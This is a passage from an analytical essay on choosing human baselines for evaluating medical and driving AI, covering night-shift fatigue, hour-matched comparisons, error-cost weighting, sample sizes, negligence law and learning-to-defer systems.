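In the paper's own figures, one nurse practitioner recognised 95% of the emergencies and urgent cases, which contradicts the summary's claim that the agent beat every clinician on both of the first two measures. This nurse practitioner rated many readings too severely but rarely used the top level, and classed only one of eight emergencies as an emergency.

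The emergency percentages are out of 40, but they are based on only 24 different readings, of which the agent recognised 23. A reading that all three clinicians called an emergency counts three times, once for each clinician. A reading that only two called an emergency counts once, as a miss for the third. The clinicians had 24 hits and 16 misses, so all three agreed on eight emergencies and one disagreed on each of the other 16.

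So a "missed emergency" here means one clinician disagreed with two colleagues. Nobody checked whether the patient later became ill. The nurse practitioner who rarely used the top level made seven of the 16 misses, and without that person the clinicians' score would rise from 60% to 72%. The agent would still be ahead, but by much less.

The humans in this comparison were six clinicians who graded readings, all of whom co-wrote the paper. The paper doesn't report what time of day they worked. They had unlimited time and a summary of each patient's history, including charts of the past month's measurements. These conditions should make the clinicians look better than they would on a night shift, when they would have to find this information between telephone calls.

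Other conditions may have made the clinicians look worse. Each clinician's median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds, while the agent took 94.5 seconds. The clinicians may have been less thorough than if they had been responsible for the patient. The agent could also search the records for relevant information, whereas the clinicians worked from the summary. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap.

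It is hard to say which set of conditions matters more, so the study does not show how the agent would compare with a clinician on duty at 4 a.m. That comparison matters for the company's argument because Kim and colleagues present the agent as a cheaper way to provide the kind of monitoring used in an earlier trial. In that trial, doctors were available day and night, and deaths among heart failure patients fell by 30%. Kim and colleagues did not measure how well doctors do this monitoring at any hour.

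### A language model that proofreads radiology reports

The other comparison is about mistakes in the text of radiology reports, such as writing "left" for "right" or leaving a finding out of the conclusion. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from early 2025, on 100 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. The researchers had planted a total of 64 mistakes in half of the reports. Twelve radiologists looked for the same mistakes through an online survey.

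The model found 60.9% of the mistakes when given only written instructions, and 84.4% when also given six example reports. Shen and colleagues compared the second result with those of six radiologists. The two residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the mistakes, the two mid-level radiologists 68.8% and 70.3%, and the two senior ones 84.4% and 93.8%. The model was significantly better than the residents. Its differences from the other four could have been due to chance, which is not surprising with only 64 mistakes to find.

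These radiologists were proofreading as a separate task, without the scans. Several conditions probably improved their scores. Half of the reports contained a mistake, which gave the radiologists good reason to keep looking, and they knew they were being assessed. Shen and colleagues say they may have overestimated human performance because of this awareness, and conclude that the model's advantage over residents might be larger in normal work.

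That conclusion is plausible but incomplete, because other conditions favoured the model. Radiologists who are unsure whether a fracture is on the left or the right can normally look at the scan, but they could not do so in the survey. Shen and colleagues also say that long reports and instructions written to suit AI may have affected the readers. Checking all 100 reports took the radiologists between 3 and 5.4 hours. Time on task could therefore have affected the results of anyone who did it in one sitting, although the test was not designed to measure that effect.

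Shen and colleagues also argue that the model has an advantage because fatigue during off-hours can affect people but not the software. They cite earlier research, including Hanna's overnight experiment, but did not test their own radiologists at different hours. The hour would matter most for the senior radiologist who tied with the model, as each missed ten of the 64 mistakes. If that radiologist missed 15 at night instead of ten, the human score would fall from 84.4% to 76.6% and the model would win. The residents were so far behind the model that tiredness would not change the result.

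We can learn little about the error rate in real work from the planted mistakes, so Shen and colleagues also ran the model on 800 unaltered emergency reports. It flagged 207, and senior radiologists confirmed a real mistake in 117 of them (56.5%). This measures how often a flag was correct, but not how many mistakes the model missed. No group of radiologists proofread the same 800 reports, so the part of the study closest to practice has no human baseline.

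### Tired people behind the reference answers

Tiredness can also affect the answers that evaluators treat as correct. In many fields, these answers come from paid workers who label thousands of examples. If their labels vary with the time of day, a program's score can rise or fall even when its output stays the same.

The largest study of this is Microsoft's *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), which analysed several hundred thousand ratings of web pages that the company had collected to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Raters judged how well each page answered a search, and the researchers converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Scores were much lower than average between 2 and 6 a.m. in the rater's time zone, and almost two points higher than average at 2 p.m.

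A two-point difference matters because two versions of a search engine usually differ by no more than a few points. If raters scored the old version at 3 a.m. and the new one at lunchtime, the new version could appear better even if it was not. Thomas and colleagues note that this could happen by accident, because a company may rate its existing system some time before it rates the replacement.

Scores could also vary by up to two points with the day of the week, and the pattern differed between countries. American raters gave noticeably higher scores at weekends, while Spanish raters gave very low ones on Mondays. Scores fell suddenly by about 1.5 points in April 2021, as a religious festival began, and the biggest changes were mostly in countries where many people observed it. The scores returned to normal when the company collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some raters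 were tired or hungry, but could not confirm this.

The daily pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for each rater's tendencies, so different people working at different hours do not explain it. Mood could also have caused it, and the study cannot separate mood from fatigue. The study also measured changes in scores rather than errors. Nobody knew the correct rating for each page, so the low scores at night could have been more accurate than the higher ones after lunch.

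Long sessions had a different effect from late hours. Scores rose by about one point for each hour that a rater worked without a long break, and ratings became faster and more alike. Thomas and colleagues think that tired raters found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it. If so, long sessions and late hours pushed scores in opposite directions, and a single correction for fatigue would not work. In other labelling jobs, researchers have found that accuracy fell during a session.

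The raters at Microsoft were trained, regularly audited and paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more incentive to hurry. The Turkish study of brain bleeds had the same problem with medical experts, because it usually treated the report of the radiologist on duty as the correct answer.

### Drivers who are never tired

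In automated driving, regulators have deliberately chosen how alert the human in the comparison should be. They have mostly chosen a better driver than the average, which includes people who are drunk, looking at their phones or half asleep.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance on motorways. It requires them to avoid the collisions that a "competent and careful human driver" could avoid. The regulation's guidance gives a numerical model of this driver. When another car starts to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes hard.

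At 60 km/h, the speed limit for these systems when the regulation was first adopted, a car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If a drowsy driver needed a second longer, the car would travel 36 metres before braking. An automated system that began to brake after 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres, would react faster than the drowsy driver and could be safer, but it could still fail the test because it would react more slowly than the model.

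Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to have two aims: that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads be safer than they would be without such vehicles. Real traffic includes tired drivers, so a vehicle slightly less safe than a careful driver could still help with the second aim while falling short of the first.

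Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, has built its own model of an ideal human driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). This driver has a human reaction time but is always sober, awake and watching any developing danger, which no real person manages for a whole shift.

In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used the NIEON model in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either NIEON or Waymo's software. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. The original drivers had avoided none, because the sample included only crashes.

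The software prevented 75% of the collisions the original drivers had. NIEON, the company's model of an attentive driver, prevented 62.5%, so the software had a third fewer collisions than the model. Any attentive person would therefore share much of the software's apparent advantage over the original drivers. The reconstructions covered only a small number of crashes, and the company was testing its own product against its own model.

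Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025 with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the margin of error is wide, but the driverless cars clearly had fewer. The human rate includes every kind of driver on those roads, so the 85% figure does not measure the driverless cars' advantage over a careful driver who is wide awake.

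Driverless taxis do not drive in the same places or at the same hours as private cars, so a city's average crash rate may be the wrong benchmark. In *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), researchers at Waymo adjusted human drivers' crash rates to match where the company's taxis had driven. In San Francisco, this raised the benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crash. A separate adjustment for time of day changed it less, from 2% lower to 16% higher.

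Even a 16% adjustment to the human crash rate could change a close result. A fleet that crashed at exactly the city's average rate would look no safer than people before the adjustment and about 14% safer after it. But the higher human rate at some hours is not a measure of fatigue, because drivers at 3 a.m. also face darkness and are more likely to be drunk, and crash records do not reliably show which of them were tired.

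## Which human comparison should an evaluation use?

The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI program at 4 a.m. should compare it with what its patients could otherwise get at that hour, which may be a tired trainee, a radiologist in another time zone or nobody until morning. A regulator deciding whether a company may sell the same program needs a stricter comparison, because buyers may also use it at noon. An average over all hours suits few decisions, since it can hide when a program would help and when it would add errors.

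### Five possible comparisons

| Comparison | What it measures | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | One human error rate averaged over all hours | Replacing people at every hour or at none |
| Rested expert | How well an alert specialist does with the usual tools | Licensing for general sale |
| Staff on duty (the hour-matched baseline) | The human error rate for the same hours and the same kind of cases | Using the program at certain hours |
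| Best affordable alternative | The error rate with a better rota, a second reader or remote reading | Staffing budgets |
| No one | The harm done by waiting | Emergency cover |

A general licence covers every hour and every kind of hospital, so a program that beats only exhausted trainees could end up replacing rested specialists. This is a good reason to require a program to do at least as well as a rested expert, much as regulators of automated driving chose an alert driver as their reference. But this test would also keep out a program that is worse than a rested specialist but better than anyone a small hospital has at night. A regulator could license such a program for a narrower use, such as covering hours when no radiologist is available.

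For fracture software, NICE, which advises the NHS on new technology, chose a human comparison close to the staff on duty. In *The technologies*, the comparator is the urgent care professional, often a nurse or a junior doctor, who reads the X-ray without AI. A later report by a radiologist or specialist radiographer counts as the correct answer. NICE also suggests that the software could make readings more consistent when staff are tired or working outside normal hours.

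*Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (Farmer, Coelho and colleagues, 2026), a review for NICE, found 16 studies of accuracy. None were from the UK, and few tested the clinicians who normally make the first reading in urgent care. The review's clinical advisers also thought the unaided readers in these studies did worse than they would have expected. If the advisers are right, the software would help less in practice than it did in the studies.

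Even at the same hour, different hospitals can have very different staff on duty. General radiologists did much worse than residents on the children's scans that Klein and colleagues studied. A program with an error rate between the two would be an improvement in a hospital where general radiologists cover the nights, but it would do worse than the existing staff in one where residents do. Each hospital therefore has to measure the error rate of its own staff.

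The last comparison in the table, with no one, is closest to the argument of One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*. The essay proposes judging AI against the best person actually able to help at that time and place, and points out that for many people this is nobody. It was written when GPT-4 was the leading model and did not consider the AI of that time safe for health care, but its standard does not depend on which model is current.

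When a hospital has no radiologist at night, someone else usually reads the scans. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) describes a Milan orthopaedic hospital where a radiologist is present for only 12 hours a day. For the rest of the day, orthopaedists with 5 to 30 years of experience in treating injuries read the X-rays, and a radiologist checks them the next morning. Software there has to do better than those orthopaedists. Comparing software with no reader at all makes sense only when a scan would otherwise go unread, and the evaluator then has to estimate how the delay affects patients.

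### Weighing misses against false alarms

A hospital should use AI at a given hour if the expected cost of its errors at that hour is lower than that of the best available alternative. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the expected cost per case is

*C* = *p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

where *p* is the share of cases at that hour that have the disease, *m* is the share of those that the reader misses, and *f* is the share of healthy cases that set off a false alarm. *L* and *F* are the harm from one miss and from one false alarm. The evaluator works out *C* for the program, the staff on duty and every other affordable option, adds what each costs to run, and picks the lowest.

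*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

Whether the program did better than the trainees on the French night shifts depends on the weights given to misses and false alarms. Over those 164 scans, the program missed two brain bleeds and raised roughly six false alarms, while the trainees missed three bleeds and raised one false alarm. If a miss does harm *L* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the total is 2*L* + 6*F* for the program and 3*L* + *F* for the trainees. The program is therefore better only if a miss does more than about five times the harm of a false alarm.

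The details of this study make it less obvious that missing a brain bleed is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon reviewed all 11 bleeds that the program missed, by day or night, and Mabit and colleagues considered only one of them clinically relevant. False alarms also take up a neurosurgeon's time, because that hospital's rules require a neurosurgeon's advice for any bleed. The comparison also rests on a difference of one bleed, so a few more nights of data could reverse it.

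*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that AI programs missed 4.09% of brain bleeds and raised false alarms on 12.65% of healthy scans, against 1.09% and 0.17% for radiologists. Because the radiologists had lower rates of both errors, no choice of the weights *L* and *F* would favour the programs. But those radiologists could see the programs' results, so the figures are weak evidence of how an unaided doctor would have done.

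The harm an error causes also depends on the hour. A false alarm at 4 a.m. may wake a surgeon or send a patient by ambulance to another hospital. A senior doctor may catch a 4 a.m. miss when checking the scan at 8 a.m., but in a clinic where no one reads the scan a second time, a miss may go unnoticed for months.

A hospital can often adjust a program to suit these harms, because many programs produce a probability and the hospital decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. An alarm is worthwhile when the expected harm of staying silent exceeds that of a false alarm. This happens when the probability is above *F* / (*F* + *L*), where *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *L* is the harm of a miss. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is one in six, or about 17%. This works only if the program is calibrated, meaning that about 17% of the patients to whom it gives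 a probability of 17% really have a bleed. An evaluation that tests a program at the manufacturer's setting may reject it even though it would have been good enough at a different setting.

Health economists compare costs with health gains using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. Farmer and colleagues built a decision tree that combined each fracture program's accuracy with the long-term costs and QALYs of correct and mistaken diagnoses. NICE's usual threshold starts at £20,000 per QALY. At that threshold, a program that costs £1 per scan must give patients an average of 26 more minutes of full health per scan. Most of the programs were good value in the main analysis, but none was under pessimistic assumptions about accuracy. Whether the programs are good value therefore depends on accuracy figures that the existing studies measured on the wrong people.

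### A worked example

The Mayo Clinic counts of errors on abdominal CT show how the choice of baseline can change a decision. Patel and colleagues give separate figures for the first and second halves of the night assignments. Suppose an AI program makes errors on 2.7% of scans at every hour, and its errors do as much harm on average as the fellows'. The last column shows what would happen if harder cases raised its error rate at night by a fifth, to 3.24%.

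| Period | Scans | Fellows' errors | AI errors at 2.7% | AI errors at 3.24% by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,195 | 44 (2.0%) | 59 | 59 |
| Night, first half | 4,537 | 115 (2.5%) | 122 | 147 |
| Night, second half | 3,358 | 125 (3.7%) | 91 | 109 |
| Total | 10,090 | 284 (2.8%) | 272 | 315 |

The pooled human error rate is 2.8%, so the AI looks very slightly better than people. If it read every scan, it would make 272 errors instead of 284. But it would do worse than the fellows during the day and in the first half of the night. If the hospital used it only in the second half of the night, for a third of the scans, the total would be 44 + 115 + 91, or 250 errors. That would prevent 34 errors, compared with 12 if the AI read every scan.

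Suppose the AI's error rate does rise at night. If it read every scan, it would make 315 errors, 31 more than the fellows made. If it read only the scans from the second half of the night, total errors would still fall to about 268. A hospital that compared the AI's daytime error rate of 2.7% with the pooled human rate of 2.8% would therefore have bought a program that increased its errors when used on every scan. Testing the program only on all scans together would have led the hospital to reject it, even though it could have helped in the second half of the night.

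Comparing the AI with a rested reader gives a different wrong answer here. If the fellows' daytime error rate of 2.0% is used as the rested reader's rate, the AI fails whether its own rate is 2.7% or 3.24%, and the hospital still has the 125 late-night errors.

Another alternative to the AI is to bring in a second fellow halfway through the night. If this fellow made errors at the same rate as the first one did in the early hours of the assignment, the second half would produce about 85 errors and the total would be 244, slightly fewer than with the AI. This estimate is optimistic, since a fellow who starts work at 1 a.m. would still be reading through the circadian low. If the extra fellow cost $150,000 a year more than the software, the hospital would spend an additional $600,000 over the four years of the study to prevent about six more errors, or roughly $100,000 per error.

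The example treats the fellows' error rates as exact. The late-night rate is based on 125 errors and could plausibly be from 3.1% to 4.4%, so the AI, with an error rate of 2.7%, might prevent as few as 13 errors or as many as 56.

### How to measure the difference

The evaluator needs answers from both the AI and people on the same cases, and the human answers should come from ordinary shifts. Many hospitals already collect these. In Nottingham, for example, *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* took its 993 overnight reports, with the consultants' corrections, from just three weeks in the summer of 2022. Nobody had to organise a special test, and the trainees were as busy and tired as usual. To get the AI's answers, the hospital would only need to run the program on the stored scans.

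A program can also run on new cases in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from clinicians so that it cannot harm patients or influence the people it is compared with. NHS researchers first ran a program this way for *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Practice varies widely, however, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that hospitals have no formal guidance on how to run these silent trials.

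The silent period matters because the human baseline is no longer available once the program is in use. An organisation then sees only the results of the arrangement it has chosen, and has to pay for a person or the AI to repeat the same task to find out how the alternatives would have done. To address this problem, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes repeating a random selection of tasks and recording each task's probability of selection. If a task had a one in five chance of selection, its result counts five times. This weighting makes the estimate right on average, even if the evaluator chose the probabilities badly.

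The rested experts who decide which answers were correct should see neither the program's answer nor the original report. Mabit's two experts saw the radiologists' reports, which may have inclined them to agree with their colleagues. In Milan, the radiologist who checked the X-rays each morning could see the software's marks. If the software and the orthopaedist both missed a fracture, the lack of a mark might have made the radiologist more likely to miss it too.

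Pairing can save much of the experts' time. When the program and the doctor give the same yes-or-no answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect which of them makes fewer errors. Experts need to settle only the disagreements. They should also read a random sample of the other scans, mixed in with the disagreements, so that they don't assume every scan is difficult. The sample also catches errors that the program and the doctor share. If the experts read one in ten of the agreed scans, each shared error they find counts as ten, as in Khosravi and Huo's method. This shortcut works less well for abdominal CT, where two readers can both be wrong about different things.

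Both readers see the same scans, so comparing them at any one hour needs no adjustment for case mix. Comparing different hours does need adjustment, as does applying the result in another hospital. Flores and colleagues warn that it generally makes no sense to compare accuracy between samples with different rates of disease. To see why, suppose that a program finds 95% of fractures and clears 90% of healthy limbs, while a doctor finds 85% and clears 98%.

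| Share of X-rays with a fracture | Program's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 97.4% |

The program does better than the doctor on a test set in which half the X-rays show a fracture, but much worse in a clinic where one in twenty shows one, because the mix of cases is different. To correct for this, the evaluator measures misses and false alarms separately for each kind of case, then weights them by how common each kind is on the shift being evaluated. This assumes that fractures seen on a Sunday night look like those seen on a Monday morning. If night patients have worse injuries or blurrier images, the evaluator has to measure errors on those cases as well.

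The results should then appear by hour, or at least by shift, with the number of cases in each.

### How many scans would it take?

Suppose that one group of late-night scans goes to the AI, which errs on 2.7%, and another to the fellows, who err on 3.7%. The usual formula for the number of scans needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the exact rate from the counts (125 of 3,358, or 3.72%), the study needs about 4,700 scans in each group, or 9,400 in all. The Mayo fellows read 3,358 late-night scans in four years, so at their pace it would take about 11 years.

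Pairing at least halves the required sample size, because the AI and the human both read every scan. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives a similar example, comparing a program that is 95% accurate with a radiologist who is 90% accurate. An unpaired study needs 435 patients in each group, while a paired study needs 438 in total.

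Their paired figure applies when the program's errors and the radiologist's are unrelated. If the errors overlap, pairing reduces the number of scans needed even further, because scans that both readers get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* favours paired designs for this reason, wherever they are technically and ethically possible. If half of the invented AI's errors fell on scans that the fellows also got wrong, about 2,800 late-night scans would be enough. The fellows' four years of work would supply that many, and a trauma centre as busy as Nottingham would collect as many overnight scans in about two months. For yes-or-no answers, an expert would have to settle only the 104 or so scans on which the AI and the fellows disagreed.

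Studies of rare errors need far larger samples. In Milan, Albano and colleagues compared the five months before the fracture software arrived with the five months after. The hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 night patients (0.22%) before and 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the study would have needed about 176,000 patients in each period, or some ten years of night shifts in all. Albano and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few recalls to detect a small improvement. Their result suggests that the software had little room to improve on these orthopaedists' work, but it does not show that the software is useless. The mistakes that the hospital caught changed the treatment of only nine patients before the software and seven after, and none of them needed an operation that the doctors had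 not already planned.

A study that looks at misses alone needs enough patients with the disease. Monti and colleagues give the number of scans as

*n* = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / (*E*² × *P*)

where *S* is the expected sensitivity, *E* the margin of error and *P* the share of patients with the disease. About 12.8% of the French night patients had a bleed. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 1,080 night scans, or nearly three years of them at the rate it collected the 164.

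### Choosing the hours in advance

A hospital that looks at the results first and then picks the hours when the AI did best will probably be disappointed. Suppose the AI and the staff are equally good at every hour, and an evaluator tests each of the 24 hours separately. With the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that the AI will look significantly better in at least one of them. The hospital might then use the AI from 3 to 4 a.m. because of a chance result.

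The worked example has a mild form of the same problem. It uses the AI in the second half of the night because, of the three periods, that was when the fellows' measured error rate was highest, and the highest of several measured rates is usually above the true rate. If the fellows' true late-night rate were 3.2%, the AI would prevent about 17 errors instead of 34. The difference is unlikely to be entirely due to chance, because Patel and colleagues planned to compare the two halves of each assignment, and there are good reasons to expect tired people to do worse late in the night.

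One safeguard is to choose the hours based on what is already known about fatigue and staffing, and to write them down before anyone sees the program's results. Another is to choose the hours using one set of data and test that choice on another. Khosravi and Huo similarly use a small pilot to plan which tasks to repeat, then base the verdict only on other tasks. A hospital with four years of scans could pick the hours from the first two years and test its choice on the last two. It should also pick whole shifts or large parts of them, since it cannot easily take a radiologist off duty for one hour in the middle of the night.

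### Is a tired doctor too low a bar?

Many people will feel that beating an exhausted trainee is little achievement, and that the comparison rewards hospitals for bad rotas. Any program looks better when the staff it is compared with perform worse. If the Mayo Clinic had doubled its night shifts and the late error rate had risen to 5%, an AI that erred on 4.5% of scans would have passed the hour-matched test, despite having a higher error rate than the fellows had on their actual schedule. Managers could then use the AI's result to justify not hiring more staff.

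Patients who arrive at 4 a.m. are treated by whoever is on shift. Rejecting the AI because a rested specialist would do better still leaves them with those staff and, in the worked example, with 125 late-night errors instead of 91. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins notes that benchmarks compare AI with real human performance, but people who argue about replacing doctors often compare it with an ideal doctor whom few patients ever meet.

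The reply is convincing for tonight, when the rota is already fixed, but much weaker for next year's budget, because the hospital could change the rota by then. The "best available human" standard has the same weakness if managers treat availability as fixed, when they partly decide it themselves. This is why the decision rule includes the best affordable alternative. An AI that errs on 4.5% of scans would make fewer errors than a fellow on a double shift but more than staff on the ordinary rota, which the hospital could evidently afford.

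People could still argue about what a hospital can afford. Double reading by senior radiologists works, for example, but Shen and colleagues describe it as often impractical in emergency departments. A hospital that says it cannot pay for better cover should have to publish the price of that cover and the number of errors it would prevent. It could also approve the AI for a limited period and repeat the comparison when the next budget is due. The new comparison should use the rota from before the AI was installed as well as the current one. Otherwise, if the hospital cut its night staff after installing the AI, the AI would look better every year.

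### The legal standard of care

English law does not lower the standard of care because a doctor is inexperienced, and a hospital can rarely defend itself by blaming its rota. The main authority on junior doctors is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, in which a majority of the Court of Appeal held that courts should judge hospital doctors by the post they are filling. A beginner in a specialised unit must show the skill that the post requires. If the doctor lacks it, the health authority that put the doctor there is liable.

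The Court of Appeal's *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017) applied this to a night shift. A one-year-old girl arrived by ambulance before 5 a.m. with a high temperature, after her parents saw her eyes rolling. A junior doctor who had been working all night examined her at about 5:20, diagnosed a cold-like infection and sent her home at 5:55. The girl had a serious bacterial infection that led to meningitis, deafness and permanent brain damage. The doctor had not found out why her parents brought her in at that hour.

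The trial judge thought that an experienced doctor would have asked, but that this was too much to expect of a junior. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because taking a patient's history is a basic skill that a junior doctor in an emergency department must perform as competently as a consultant. Lord Justice Jackson compared this to the rule for learner drivers, whom the courts judge as if they were competent and experienced. He acknowledged the pressure on junior doctors who work all night, but the court still found the doctor negligent. The court did not rule separately on fatigue, but an allowance for tiredness would be hard to reconcile with a general rule that disregards a defendant's personal limitations.

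The legal standard is a reasonably competent person in the same post. That person still doesn't have to match a rested expert at every task, since some tasks, such as noticing very subtle signs of illness, may need experience that a junior post does not require. None of the five comparisons in the table quite matches this standard.

Hospitals also have duties of their own. *Stretched Hospital Resources In The Covid World* (Hough, 2020) collects cases on this to help lawyers resist the defence that a hospital was short of resources. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, a hospital spread over separate sites failed to get a senior doctor to a mother in time to deliver her second twin one evening in 1970. The Court of Appeal rejected the hospital's argument that delays were inherent in such a system and held the authority liable. In *Robertson v Nottingham Health Authority*, Lord Justice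 Brooke said that a health authority has a duty to establish a proper system of care and cannot pass this duty on to anyone else. Hough was arguing for one side, but the passages he quotes leave little doubt that a badly organised service can itself be negligent.

These cases concern people, and a court might treat software differently. If it followed the same reasoning, a hospital that gave a junior doctor's work to a program could not defend a bad mistake by showing that the doctor would have been tired. The hour-matched baseline can show that patients are better off with the program than without it, but a patient the program harmed could still ask whether a competent doctor in that post would have made the same mistake.

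## When people are tired, should AI take over or assist?

For most night work, the evidence favours letting AI assist, provided somebody checks its answers. If the person on duty accepts them without checking, assistance works no better than a takeover. In that case, a hospital might do better to let the AI answer overnight and have a rested radiologist review the results in the morning. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have rarely tested AI help on tired professionals during real night shifts.

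### Dividing the cases

Learning to defer means training a system to decide, case by case, whether the machine or a human expert should answer. The standard rule gives a case to the expert if

P(the expert is right on this case) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right on this case)

Suppose a program estimates a 90% probability that an X-ray shows a fracture. The expert should read the X-ray if they are right about 95% of similar ones, but the program should answer if the expert is right about only 85%. The system learns to estimate both probabilities from past cases that have both an expert's answer and the correct one.

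Most of these systems assume that the expert is equally reliable at every hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes the expert's probability of being correct depend on the time, so the same X-ray could go to the radiologist at 9 a.m. and to the program at 4 a.m. This helps only if fatigue changes which of the two is more accurate. If the radiologist is still more accurate at 4 a.m., the X-ray should go to the radiologist at both hours.

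One version of Mou and colleagues' system learns a separate rule for each position in a session, such as the 30th image. Another version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case and also receives feedback on whether the expert's last checked answer was right. It gets this feedback only on cases it gave to the expert. If it stops giving cases to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered, so they suggest sending an occasional case as a test.

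For their main experiment, Mou and colleagues used records of 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small pictures. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second, and nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks. The researchers based their simulated experts on three of the 18.

| How the worker's accuracy changed | Ordinary system | Adapts to time and feedback | Adapts to time only |
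|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed after about 120 pictures | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Dropped briefly, then recovered | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Declined in the second half, then partly recovered | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The gains ranged from 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points across both versions. They were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' real answers, although in that test the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from knowing when in a session each worker usually got worse. Feedback on recent answers added at most 0.4 points, though it helped more when a worker departed from the usual pattern.

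The gain would be smaller for a typical worker, since the 18 workers were fewer than 1% of the total and Mou and colleagues picked three with clear patterns. The largest gain came from a worker who failed four of the ten attention checks and may have stopped trying rather than become tired.

They also tested the system on chest X-rays, measuring its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a given problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average over 14 findings rose from 0.792 with the ordinary system to 0.837 with the one that adapts to time.

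No radiologist took part in this test. The simulated radiologist's accuracy declined along a curve taken from a study of 117,402 trainee reports, which measured how much the final reports differed from the trainees' drafts, not how many diagnoses were wrong. Mou and colleagues stretched the curve to run from 69.5% to 88.5% accuracy. Those limits reflect how well individual radiologists recognised a hard finding and an easy one, not how their accuracy varied at different hours.

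Even that range was too small to change who should read the X-rays. The study therefore amplified the changes within each day sixfold, so that the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. It describes this as a stress test rather than an estimate of real performance. With realistic fatigue, the best division of the X-rays might be the same all week.

Live feedback would also be hard to use in a hospital. The Mayo Clinic fellows read about five abdominal scans a night and made an error roughly once every six nights, which is too few errors to show whether a fellow was tired on a given night. The corrections also came up to ten hours later.

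### When each case adds to the fatigue

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats fatigue as a result of the system's choices about which cases to send to a person. Only cases sent to the person add to the workload, one unit each. The simulated person's performance improves over the first few cases, then declines as the workload builds up. The system therefore has to account for later cases, because giving the person an easy case now makes a mistake on a hard one more likely later.

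A hypothetical night shift shows the difference planning makes. Suppose 100 easy scans and 100 hard ones arrive, evenly mixed. A radiologist misreads 2% of the first 100 scans they read and 6% of any after that, whether easy or hard. The AI misreads 3% of easy scans and 9% of hard ones.

| Who reads the scans | Errors |
|---|---|
| AI reads everything | 12 |
| Radiologist reads everything | 8 |
| Whoever is more accurate at that moment | 6.5 |
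| AI takes the easy scans from the start | 5 |

Early in the night, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI even on easy scans, so a system that assigns each scan based on that scan alone sends all the early ones to the radiologist. By the second half of the night, the radiologist is tired and has a 6% error rate on hard scans. If the AI takes the easy scans all night, the radiologist never reads more than 100 scans, and that error rate stays at 2%.

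The late-night human baseline therefore depends on what the AI does earlier. A hospital that measured its radiologists' late-night error rate before it bought the AI would get 6%, which is three times the rate under the new arrangement. An hour-matched baseline has to be measured under the arrangement the hospital intends to use.

Relieving people early works only if their fatigue comes from the workload. It would do little about the circadian low or having been awake since the previous morning. It also works less well if the remaining cases are more tiring. Suppose a hard scan tires the radiologist three times as much as an easy one. The radiologist would then reach the higher error rate after about 67 hard scans, and the total would be about 6.3 errors, hardly better than the 6.5 without planning. Zhang and colleagues assume that every case is equally tiring and acknowledge that this is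 unrealistic.

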